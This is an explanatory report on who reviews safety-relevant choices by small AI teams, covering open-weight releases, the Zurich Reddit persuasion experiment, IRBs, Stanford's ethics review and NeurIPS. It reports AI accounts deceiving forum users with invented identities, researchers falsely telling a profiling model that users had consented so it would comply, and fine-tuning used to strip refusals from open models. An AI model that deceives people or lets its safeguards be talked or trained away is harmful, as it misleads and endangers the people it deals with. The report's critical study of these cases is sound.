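# Who reviews safety-relevant decisions by independent AI researchers and small teams

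## What small teams decide, and what counts as review

Much AI research happens outside the largest AI companies, in university groups, startups and nonprofits, and by hobbyists working alone. A small team has no safety staff, no outside evaluators and few or none of the legal duties that the biggest developers have. Some of its decisions still affect other people's safety, because a model can help its users do harm and an experiment can harm its participants. Prior review means that someone outside the team examines such a decision before the work begins or the model is released. Ethics boards often provide this for research on human subjects, but models are usually released without it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the decision to release them "rests solely on the judgment of their developers".

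A small team makes four decisions that matter here. It decides what to train, which means choosing the data and the skill or behaviour the model should learn from it. It decides what to test and on whom; some tests need only a computer, while others put a model in front of people who may not know it is there. It decides what to publish, whether papers, data, code or a description of the method. And it decides whether to release the model's weights. A team can make these decisions separately. For example, it can describe a model in full without releasing the weights, or release the weights without a paper.

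### Why one person can start near the frontier

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed structure of arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's output fits the training data. Anyone who has the file of finished weights has the model. A company with a closed model keeps that file on its own servers and sends customers only the output, so it can monitor how they use the model, refuse service to some of them and shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model puts the file online, and anyone can then "download, run, and modify" it, in the words of *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

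Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code as well as their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. So people who build on someone else's weights can seldom check what data the model was trained on.

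Making a capable model from nothing is expensive, and the usual measure of the expense is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of text needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, to change its behaviour or skills. If someone fine-tunes that same model on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 novels, the formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 200,000 times fewer. The person who pays for the small run gets the benefit of the large one. This is also why the compute that a small team has spent is a poor guide to what its model can do, a difficulty for the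 legal thresholds that count compute.

Another shortcut is distillation, in which a team trains its model on a stronger model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning. The team needs enough of those answers, but not the stronger model's weights.

How close to the frontier a small team starts depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap at 93 days as of December 3, 2026. The gap is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the current best open-weight model on a common index of benchmarks. The open-weight leader, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November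 4, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Three months is probably toward the low end. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. For safety, the gap in hacking skills may be more informative. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, puts that gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI found a gap of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

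The leading open models are so large that a hobbyist who has the file still has to rent hardware to run or alter it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that in July 2026 demand for Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, exceeded the computing capacity of its developer, Moonshot AI. A hobbyist can instead use a smaller model on a home machine, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

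Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. Casper, an MIT researcher who works on safeguards against this, says in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, brings up about 7,000 models that users have fine-tuned to have no safeguards. Casper reports that the best methods for making a finished model resist such tampering usually withstand a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and a couple of hundred at most. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works about ten times better, though Casper calls that result a proof of concept.

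### Four questions, and what a reviewer can do

Four questions bring out how much review a decision really had.

1. Who decided? Often it is one person, and then it matters whether a supervisor, employer or funder knew.
2. Who saw it beforehand? A colleague on the same project does not count as outside review, and an outsider who arrives at the last minute counts for little. Even at the big companies, outside testers until recently often got only the finished model, shortly before its public release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) complains.
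3. Who could have stopped it? Someone may have read every line of a draft and had no means of holding it back. Someone else may have had the power and never heard of the project.
4. What happened afterwards? The answer takes in harm, complaints, takedowns and copies, and whether the team changed course. With open weights it needs some care. Nobody can reliably monitor what people do with a downloaded model, as Casper points out, so the absence of reported harm is weak evidence that there was none.

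The third question involves a distinction that people often miss when they call something "reviewed", between advice, a binding veto and correction after the fact. An adviser can object, but the team can still go ahead. A reviewer with a binding veto, such as an ethics board that can turn down a study, can stop the work from proceeding. Correction comes after the team has acted, as when a website takes a model down, a journal retracts a paper, a regulator imposes a fine, or other researchers criticise the team in public until it gives way.

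How much a team can correct afterwards depends on what it has done. A company can withdraw a closed model within hours. If a website removes an open-weight model, that stops new downloads from the site, but existing copies still work. A team that has tested a model on people without telling them can apologise and delete the data, but it can't undo the test. So the case for a veto, or at least for early advice, is strongest when a decision would be hard to correct later.

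Advice also carries more weight when the adviser can speak publicly, and the largest companies have recently moved partway toward allowing this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR publishes its results, though Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR was free to say so. In November, OpenAI took on Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI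 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the access falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. They have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses the December date faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Most of these arrangements therefore amount to advice with a right to publish, and OpenAI describes outside assessments as "helping to inform" its deployment decisions.

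### Two starting intuitions

Many people's first reaction is that small teams add little risk and that review would only burden them. This argument depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it. If that reasoning was sound for OpenAI, it seems to also cover a student who fine-tunes a public model to write better Welsh.

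According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's assignment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years, which is more labour than many small teams put into the model itself. If that burden made such teams give up, everyone else would lose too. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. "None of them asked permission," Mozilla's chief technology officer writes approvingly. Casper, despite the warnings, thinks it hard to overstate how much good open weights do by spreading power and making safety research possible.

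This argument has two weaknesses. First, the claim that a release adds little risk is empirical, and OpenAI had to attack its own model before making it. A small team that skips the test may well be right about its model, but it is guessing. Second, as Özcan and colleagues object, the baseline moves. If each of ten successive releases raises the success rate on some harmful task by 5 percent over the one before, every team can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the rate rises by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without anyone reviewing the total.

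The opposite intuition is that a team's small size is no excuse, because nobody can recall a released model. What a stranger can do with the weights doesn't depend on whether a company of thousands or a lone student uploaded them. The models are also now capable enough for this to matter. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI found that its successor, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai is not a small team, but anyone who downloads its models, improves them at such tasks and uploads the result makes the same kind of release decision.

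Permanence removes the chance to fix a mistake, but it does not make a model dangerous. Losing that chance matters a great deal if the model can do serious harm, and hardly at all if it is, for example, a Welsh translation model. Team size also does not determine how much a team has added. Re-uploading a public model under a new name adds almost nothing, but teaching it a skill its developer deliberately left out may add a lot, even with the same rented machine and in the same week. The two intuitions therefore conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the typical small release and the other is about the worst one. The practical difficulty is telling them apart beforehand without examining every release.

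Both are about models that are released. An experiment on people can harm them even if the team uses a model that is already public and never releases one itself, and marginal risk in the sense above doesn't help assess that harm. The important questions are what the researchers do to their subjects and whether the subjects agreed to it.

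## The Zurich Reddit experiment and the limits of ethics boards

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers did not tell the forum's volunteer moderators or the people the accounts debated. An ethics committee had read the plan beforehand and advised precautions that the researchers did not take. The study deceived people who had not consented to take part, which is the kind of work ethics boards exist to examine, so it is a fair test of how much such boards can do.

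### The experiment and its results

The team described its method in an anonymous abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, written while the experiment was still running. Software skipped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post they were answering. In the personalised condition, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and passed those guesses to the models that wrote the reply. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, a further model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and one of the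 team's accounts posted the winner after at least ten minutes.

A researcher checked every comment to keep out harmful ones, but many got through. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that described being the victim of statutory rape at 15, another that wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. *META*, the forum moderators' public notice about the experiment (CMV Mod Team, 2025), also lists a bot that posed as a trauma counsellor. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed some identity for the writer, such as a profession, a nationality or a past trauma. A language model coded the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed found no systematic errors in the 100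 identity labels they checked.

In all, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. The rates in the team's abstract are higher and are based on 478 of 1,061 posts, after the team excluded those that had since disappeared from the forum.

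| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The team estimated that the AI replies did three to six times as well as human ones, and that the personalised replies beat 99 percent of individual users. The comparison is somewhat biased in the AI's favour, because the human figure includes every direct reply to a post, however careless, while each AI reply was the best of 16. Invented personal experiences may also explain part of the lead. A human commenter who has never survived an assault can't honestly cite that experience, and the study had no condition in which the bots were truthful about themselves. The gap is still large enough that the models were probably very persuasive.

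The personalised and generic conditions differ by about one percentage point, and their intervals almost coincide. So the profiling, the most intrusive part of the design, brought no measurable gain. The team also falsely told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This was presumably to keep the model from refusing the task.

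### What the committee advised and why it did not bind

The Ethics Committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The Reddit study was one of four in an application about using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. Because r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI, following the last recommendation would have ruled out the experiment as it was run.

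The researchers nevertheless gave the moderators an approval number and wrote in their abstract that the ethics committee had approved the study. Both sides can be right, since a Zurich committee can give a favourable opinion and list reservations at the same time. A university spokesperson explained that the faculty committees' assessments are recommendations without legal force and that the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out the project.

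It is also doubtful that the committee reviewed the study that took place. According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had authorised "values based arguments", and the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones during the experiment without consulting it again. The researchers had told the moderators of a provision that lets a group of studies go to the committee together before the details of each are settled, which saves time when the studies are routine. As a result, the committee gave its opinion on an outline that may not have included the profiling and invented life stories that later caused most of the anger.

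The lead researcher then changed jobs. The university told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that this person left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, and that none of the university's researchers or students took part while it ran. The university therefore considered the researchers responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling, but said she did not know whom to investigate because she did not know whether the university, the faculty or some individuals had conducted the research. A university's ethics review depends on its authority over its staff, and this project seems to have continued after the lead researcher's employment ended.

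The forum's moderators and Reddit could also have stopped the experiment. The moderators say they would have refused permission, but the researchers did not tell them about it until March 17, 2025, after data collection had ended. The moderators do not oppose research in general, and when Retraction Watch was preparing *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, they gave it a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. Reddit could have banned the accounts, and it did remove several for breaking its terms of service, without knowing that they were part of an experiment.

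### What happened afterwards

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise and to prevent publication. The ethics commission investigated and issued the principal investigator a formal warning. It replied that it had no legal authority to block publication. It also said that doing so would be disproportionate, because the study yielded important insights and its risks, including trauma, were "minimal". It promised stricter review, including consultation with communities before experiments on them.

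The moderators published their notice on April 26. Within three days Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, had called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. By then the researchers had also decided not to publish, and they later apologised. Reddit told Research Live that it had refined its automated detection tools (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The university announced a further investigation into both the incident and its own assessment procedures. No result appears to be public, so the warning is the university's only known sanction.

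Public anger achieved more in three days than the complaint had in a month, but it came too late to help the people in the experiment. The findings also remain in circulation, because Retraction Watch keeps a copy of the abstract online.

Critics and the commission disagree about how much harm the study did. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and said the users' reactions were themselves evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more worried about the forum, which depends on its members' trust that they are arguing with people. Neither these critics nor the commission had measurements of the harm. The commission's assessment of "minimal" is still hard to accept, because some of the replies went to people discussing sexual violence,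 and a made-up account from a supposed fellow victim is not an ordinary risk of conversation.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, explains that a board can waive consent if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. The researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. If the research takes place inside a community, they also need permission from whoever looks after it, as they would from the head of a school. Hurst would have insisted on the moderators' permission, so a board with a veto that shared her view would have stopped the experiment. But she admits that she might not have foreseen a bot posing as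 a trauma therapist. A board can only judge what is in the protocol it reads, so a rule that researchers must bring changes back for approval matters nearly as much as the veto itself.

The question could be studied in less intrusive ways. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, without involving live users. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people consented to take part in research but did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. A departmental ethics committee at Oxford and a research board at AISI approved that study, which found that AI could out-persuade even expert humans. The Zurich team would answer that paid volunteers who know they are in an experiment behave differently from people arguing on their own time. That is a real limitation and a reason to want a field experiment, but it does not settle whether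 this one was worth imposing on people who hadn't agreed to it.

### What an American board covers

In the United States, the equivalent committee is the institutional review board (IRB). Its powers come from the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes a plain copy, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The department's own version is *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), part 46 of title 45 in the Code of Federal Regulations, cited as 45 CFR 46.

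An IRB can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's management may not overrule a rejection. Zurich's committee had no such veto. Researchers must also get approval before changing a study, unless a subject is in immediate danger. If the Common Rule had applied in Zurich, the switch to personalised replies would have clearly breached it. But the rule covers only projects that meet several conditions, and much AI work fails to meet at least one of them.

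The rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An institution that wants funding or other support from the agency must assure it in writing that it will comply. Before non-exempt research begins, the institution must also certify that an IRB has approved the study. Many universities choose to apply the same review to all their research on people, whoever funds it. Some states add their own requirements. Maryland, for example, requires all human-subjects research in the state to follow the federal rule.

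The project must also be research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two versions of a chatbot to see which keeps customers longer can say it is only improving a product. The same comparison is research if the company runs it to publish a paper about persuasion, even if nothing changes for the customers.

There must also be a human subject, which the rule defines as a living person about whom the investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. Interaction includes any communication, so a bot's reply to a stranger on Reddit would count even though the exchange is public. Information is private if the person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording, or that it will not become public, so most posts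 on an open forum are not private.

Most model training falls outside the rule on this point. If nobody can readily tell whom a text is about, the text isn't identifiable, and a researcher who only analyses it has no human subjects as the rule defines them. The exemptions in Section 104 of the rule include the reuse of identifiable information that is publicly available, or that the researcher records without identifiers, provided the researcher doesn't contact the people or try to identify them again. Jaidka and Ahmed treated their study as exempt from IRB review because it concerned public posts by machines, although the same 1,532 comments had been part of an experiment on people when the bots posted them.

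Researchers who use public posts seldom go to an ethics board. Only 13.9 percent of the studies of Reddit data in a 2021 survey mentioned an IRB or anything similar, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*. The same article reports that a team at Liverpool John Moores University had ethical approval but retracted its paper after complaints that the work had distressed the community it described. Formal approval therefore does not guarantee that the people studied will find the research acceptable, even when the researchers have not interfered with them.

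A project that passes all these tests goes to the board, which weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the project may produce. But under 45 CFR 46.111, the risks it weighs should not include the "possible long-range effects" of what people later do with that knowledge. The regulation gives the effect of research on public policy as an example.

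This clause matters a great deal for AI. A board that reviewed the Zurich study would count the distress of a user who confided in an AI posing as a survivor. It would not count the chance that a propagandist might copy the method, although the paper's abstract included a warning about AI-powered botnets. The board would therefore count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit without counting the harm others might do with it. If a team wants to release a model's weights, nearly all the danger lies in what others will later do with them, and that danger is outside an IRB's remit even when it reviews the project.

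In 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel that advised HHS on these regulations, issued recommendations on AI research. SACHRP said a board should first ask whether an AI project is research and whether it involves human subjects under the existing definitions, as it would with any other project. SACHRP could only recommend, and its advice did not change the rule.

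ChatGPT came out that November, and advances in the technology have since made the rule's definitions harder to apply. A small team can now hold thousands of conversations with strangers, which the definition of interaction covers well enough. It can also have a model read a pseudonymous person's old posts and infer their age, ethnicity and politics. Whether that counts as generating "identifiable private information" depends on how readily someone could work out who the person is, which gets easier as models improve. The 2018 text partly anticipated this problem by requiring the agencies to re-examine the meaning of the phrase at least every four years, with experts in re-identification, and to list technologies that turn anonymous data into identifiable data. If the agencies took a broad view of inference by language models, some work on public text would again fall under the rule, though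 the long-range clause would still apply to it.

### Three projects under the rule

Suppose a professor with a federal grant fine-tunes an open-weight model on public text. The university has given its assurance and the work is clearly research, but it involves no human subjects because the professor neither interacts with anyone nor uses private information. At most, an administrator will confirm this in a short letter, and the professor can then put the weights online. The lack of review does no harm if the text was a collection of recipes, but the Common Rule wouldn't require review even if it was a collection of published methods for attacking industrial control systems. If the professor later asks students to chat with the model and records how they respond, that small and probably harmless study could well need the board's attention.

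A startup might test whether its chatbot can persuade users to buy a more expensive subscription by trying several styles of argument on them without telling them. This resembles the Zurich experiment much more closely than the professor's project does, because the users are living people and the company manipulates what they see and records what they do. But the startup has no obligations under the Common Rule unless the experiment has federal support, such as a small-business grant, or the startup operates somewhere like Maryland and the test counts as research.

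In 2014, academics, lawyers and politicians criticised Facebook for a much larger experiment, in which it secretly altered users' news feeds to see how their moods changed. A co-author of the paper worked at Cornell University, whose IRB concluded that it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell professor had seen only results. The journal that published the paper later expressed concern about the lack of consent, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. A startup can therefore run such an experiment without ethics review, and involving a university researcher who sees only the results may not trigger one. Consumer protection and privacy law still apply to the company, but they are usually enforced only after the experiment has taken place.

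In the third project, an unaffiliated researcher with no grant repeats the Zurich experiment from home with a rented model and a few dozen accounts. No institution has given an assurance and no agency is paying, so the Common Rule does not forbid the experiment, require anyone to read the plan, or give deceived users a body to complain to. The researcher is still subject to the platform's terms, privacy law, and the requirements of any journal they want to publish in. The leader of the Zurich study was in a similar position after leaving the university, except that an ethics committee had read an early version of the plan and could receive complaints.

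### Paying for a review, or requiring one

Startups and lone researchers can pay a commercial IRB to review their studies, typically for a few thousand dollars. WCG and Advarra are the best known in the United States. Most of the work these boards do is for drug and device companies, which need a board's approval by law. A small team that pays gets an outsider to read its protocol and consent form, and a letter that journals will usually accept. This is a realistic option for an experiment on users, and the fee is small compared with the damage from a public scandal.

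The weakness of commercial review is that the customer picks the reviewer. In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent three commercial boards a made-up trial of a surgical gel. Two rejected it and one approved it. A drug company that gets a refusal still has a regulator to worry about, but a hobbyist can drop the application and carry on. Like other IRBs, a commercial board considers only risks to human subjects, so it would most likely tell someone who wants to upload a fine-tuned model that there is nothing to review.

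Marymount University in Virginia has closed a different gap by requiring all research involving AI to go to its IRB. Under the usual arrangement, a researcher who thinks a project has no human subjects may never contact the board, and people are not always good judges of their own projects. At Marymount, the professor in the example above would have to submit the fine-tuning plan, so somebody outside the project would hear of it before it began. This helps, especially when a project starts with public data and later comes to include conversations with people.

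It is less clear whether the Marymount board can do much about a pure modelling project. A university may give its board a wider task than the federal rule does. But if the members use the criteria they know, they will ask about consent and privacy, find no problem, and approve a model that is dangerous for other reasons. The rule also applies only within the university, and a researcher who leaves takes the project along, as in Zurich.

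### Why boards are narrow

Many people who work with IRBs would not want them to judge the wider effects of AI, and they have good reasons, one of which is that the boards lack the expertise. An IRB needs only five members, including at least one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution. Such a group can tell whether a consent form is honest, but it would struggle to estimate whether a set of model weights makes a cyberattack easier, and few boards could run the tests that might show it. Approval from people who can't assess a danger may be worse than no approval, because others will rely on it. The Zurich abstract cited the ethics committee to reassure readers about a study on which the committee had expressed serious doubts.

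Delay is another problem. Most board members do this work on top of their ordinary jobs, and each harmless project they review leaves less time for the risky ones. If every student who fine-tunes a model had to wait weeks for approval, some would give up and others would stop describing their work as research. Boards under pressure also look for shortcuts, such as Zurich's group application. It outlined four studies together, and the only one that used bots needed much more attention than an outline allowed.

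The argument from academic freedom best explains the long-range clause. Research on drug policy, policing or immigration can change what governments do, and some people will always regard the change as harm. A board allowed to weigh such effects could block a study because its members disliked where the results might lead. Forecasts about AI are open to the same abuse, and often there is no agreed forecast to begin with. The Zurich researchers argued that their findings would help platforms defend themselves against manipulation, and a sceptic could have replied that they would help the manipulators. The five volunteers on the faculty committee had no reliable way to decide which claim was right.

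None of this excuses what happened in Zurich, where the research harmed its own subjects and the committee had noticed the main problems. The committee needed the power to require changes, and the researchers needed a duty to return for review when they changed the plan. American IRBs already have both safeguards for the research they cover. Even if every board had them, the professor's model would still go unexamined, because reviewing it would not be part of any board's job. The three defences are weaker as arguments against anyone doing that job than as arguments against giving it to an IRB. Stanford has tried giving it to a separate panel with different members and a different question to answer.

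## Stanford's funding review and the NeurIPS ethics review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) panel examines AI projects for potential harm to society, which is outside an IRB's remit. It began in 2020, the same year that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, started asking authors about such harm and sending papers that raised concerns to ethics reviewers. The main difference is that Stanford's panel reviews a plan before the researchers receive funding, while the NeurIPS reviewers read a paper about work that is mostly finished.

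### How the Stanford review works

Stanford's funding review grew out of a failed grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, wrote in an email about the application that IRBs deal with risks to human subjects, not to human society. Her colleague Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, recalls in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he kept thinking about the comment until he turned it into a procedure. He and Satz developed it with the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus. Most AI projects at Stanford never go to the IRB, but researchers do have to apply for funding. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which runs grant competitions within the university, agreed to withhold grants until applicants had completed the new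 review.

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the statement of a page or more that applicants attach to their proposal. In the first part, they name the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

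HAI judges scientific merit first and sends the panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors read each proposal, usually one who knows the general field and one from a different discipline. They write comments and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. All applicants receive the comments. The panel clears some projects immediately and asks the other applicants to reply, which can take several rounds before it recommends for or against funding.

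HAI kept the final decision, so the panel's role is formally advisory. Its advice has more force than that of Zurich's ethics committee because the researchers cannot get the money while the exchange continues.

One of the larger projects in the first year was to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system that learned to keep students enrolled would focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those likely to drop out. The panel accepted the researchers' promise to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the tutors on diverse groups of students and consult experts on educational equity.

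The panel was more lenient with a project on remote sensing for environmental purposes. The applicants admitted that authoritarian states could use such models for surveillance, but made the marginal-risk argument that those states already had the resources to build their own. The panellists objected that naming a danger does nothing to prevent it, and that the applicants had only assumed that a malicious user would prefer other data. They still cleared the project without asking for a reply.

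### What the evaluation measured

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones (29 percent), three of them more than once. It eventually recommended every project, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and got answers from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design. Among the six whose proposals the panel had sent back for more work, four (67 percent) said so. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, though 37 percent of those whose proposals the panel had cleared immediately would do so only if required.

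Interviews with 16 researchers clarify what "influenced" meant. Four could name a concrete change they had made. One of them, an engineer studying how buildings affect people's well-being, was reorganising the research around privacy. Another six were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their plans. Five thought it had changed nothing. The last said it might have, but the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already complete.

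The evaluation also includes a measure that doesn't depend on what researchers say about themselves. One of the organisers compared the applicants' statements with the panel's comments, and a second organiser checked a sample. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panellists raised at least one risk that the applicants had not mentioned. So outsiders with different training notice risks that a team misses, even when the team has just been told to look for them. The comparison doesn't measure how serious those risks were.

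All this is weak evidence that the review makes research safer. The 58 percent comes from about two dozen people describing their own behaviour, and a third of the projects did not respond. Nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had chosen this grant programme because of its ethics review. There was no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review. The people who designed the process also evaluated it, although they brought in outsiders for the interviews. The evaluation covers one wealthy university and doesn't try to measure whether the review prevented any harm. It does show fairly well that researchers will tolerate such a review and that some change their plans because of it.

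### From one institute to other funders

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation asked for views on how to handle the ethical and social risks of the projects it funds. In their response, Stanford HAI (2024) and the ESR's organisers reported that the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, involving more than 250 researchers and $67 million in funding. Bias was the most common risk, raised in 80 percent of HAI's projects, and deliberate misuse came up in 61 percent.

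One ESR case resembles the release decisions that small teams face. A group wanted to build a model to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. The sample risks in the ESR's instructions made the researchers realise that someone could use the model to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor its use, and the panel urged them to do more. After consulting federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily returned to the panel, which began to develop a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

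The organisers advised the NSF to build on its existing application and review process. Applicants must already describe how their work could benefit society, and the organisers suggested asking about possible harm in the same part of the application. They also thought that adding one or two reviewers to an existing panel might take less time than creating a separate process. The response has no new evidence on whether the review changes research or prevents harm.

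Reviewers' workload is probably the main obstacle to a wider system. Magnus has said that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that professors would have to read only about half of the proposals if staff or junior researchers sorted them first.

Stanford University (2023) reported that other programmes and schools at the university were exploring the ESR and that several large technology companies were using it as a model. The Stanford Daily reported that some researchers had also asked the panel for advice on projects it did not have to review. The ESR still had a page on the university's website in July 2026. The published results all seem to come from Stanford, and it is unclear how many other institutions have adopted the full process.

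Some public funders in Europe already make funding depend on ethics review. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) funds only organisations that have procedures for following its ethics guidance. Under its *Framework for research ethics*, it may consider suspending or ending a grant if an ethics committee demands changes so large that the project no longer qualifies. The European Union has ethics experts examine proposals selected for funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) studies this process in two of the EU's large research programmes. Review before funding is therefore workable on a much larger scale than Stanford's, at least for conventional research ethics.

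### From impact statements to a checklist at NeurIPS

NeurIPS receives papers from all over the world, and getting one accepted can advance a researcher's career. In 2020 it required every author to include a section on the work's broader impact, good and bad. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for a team of ethics experts, but the conference could not reject it on ethical grounds alone.

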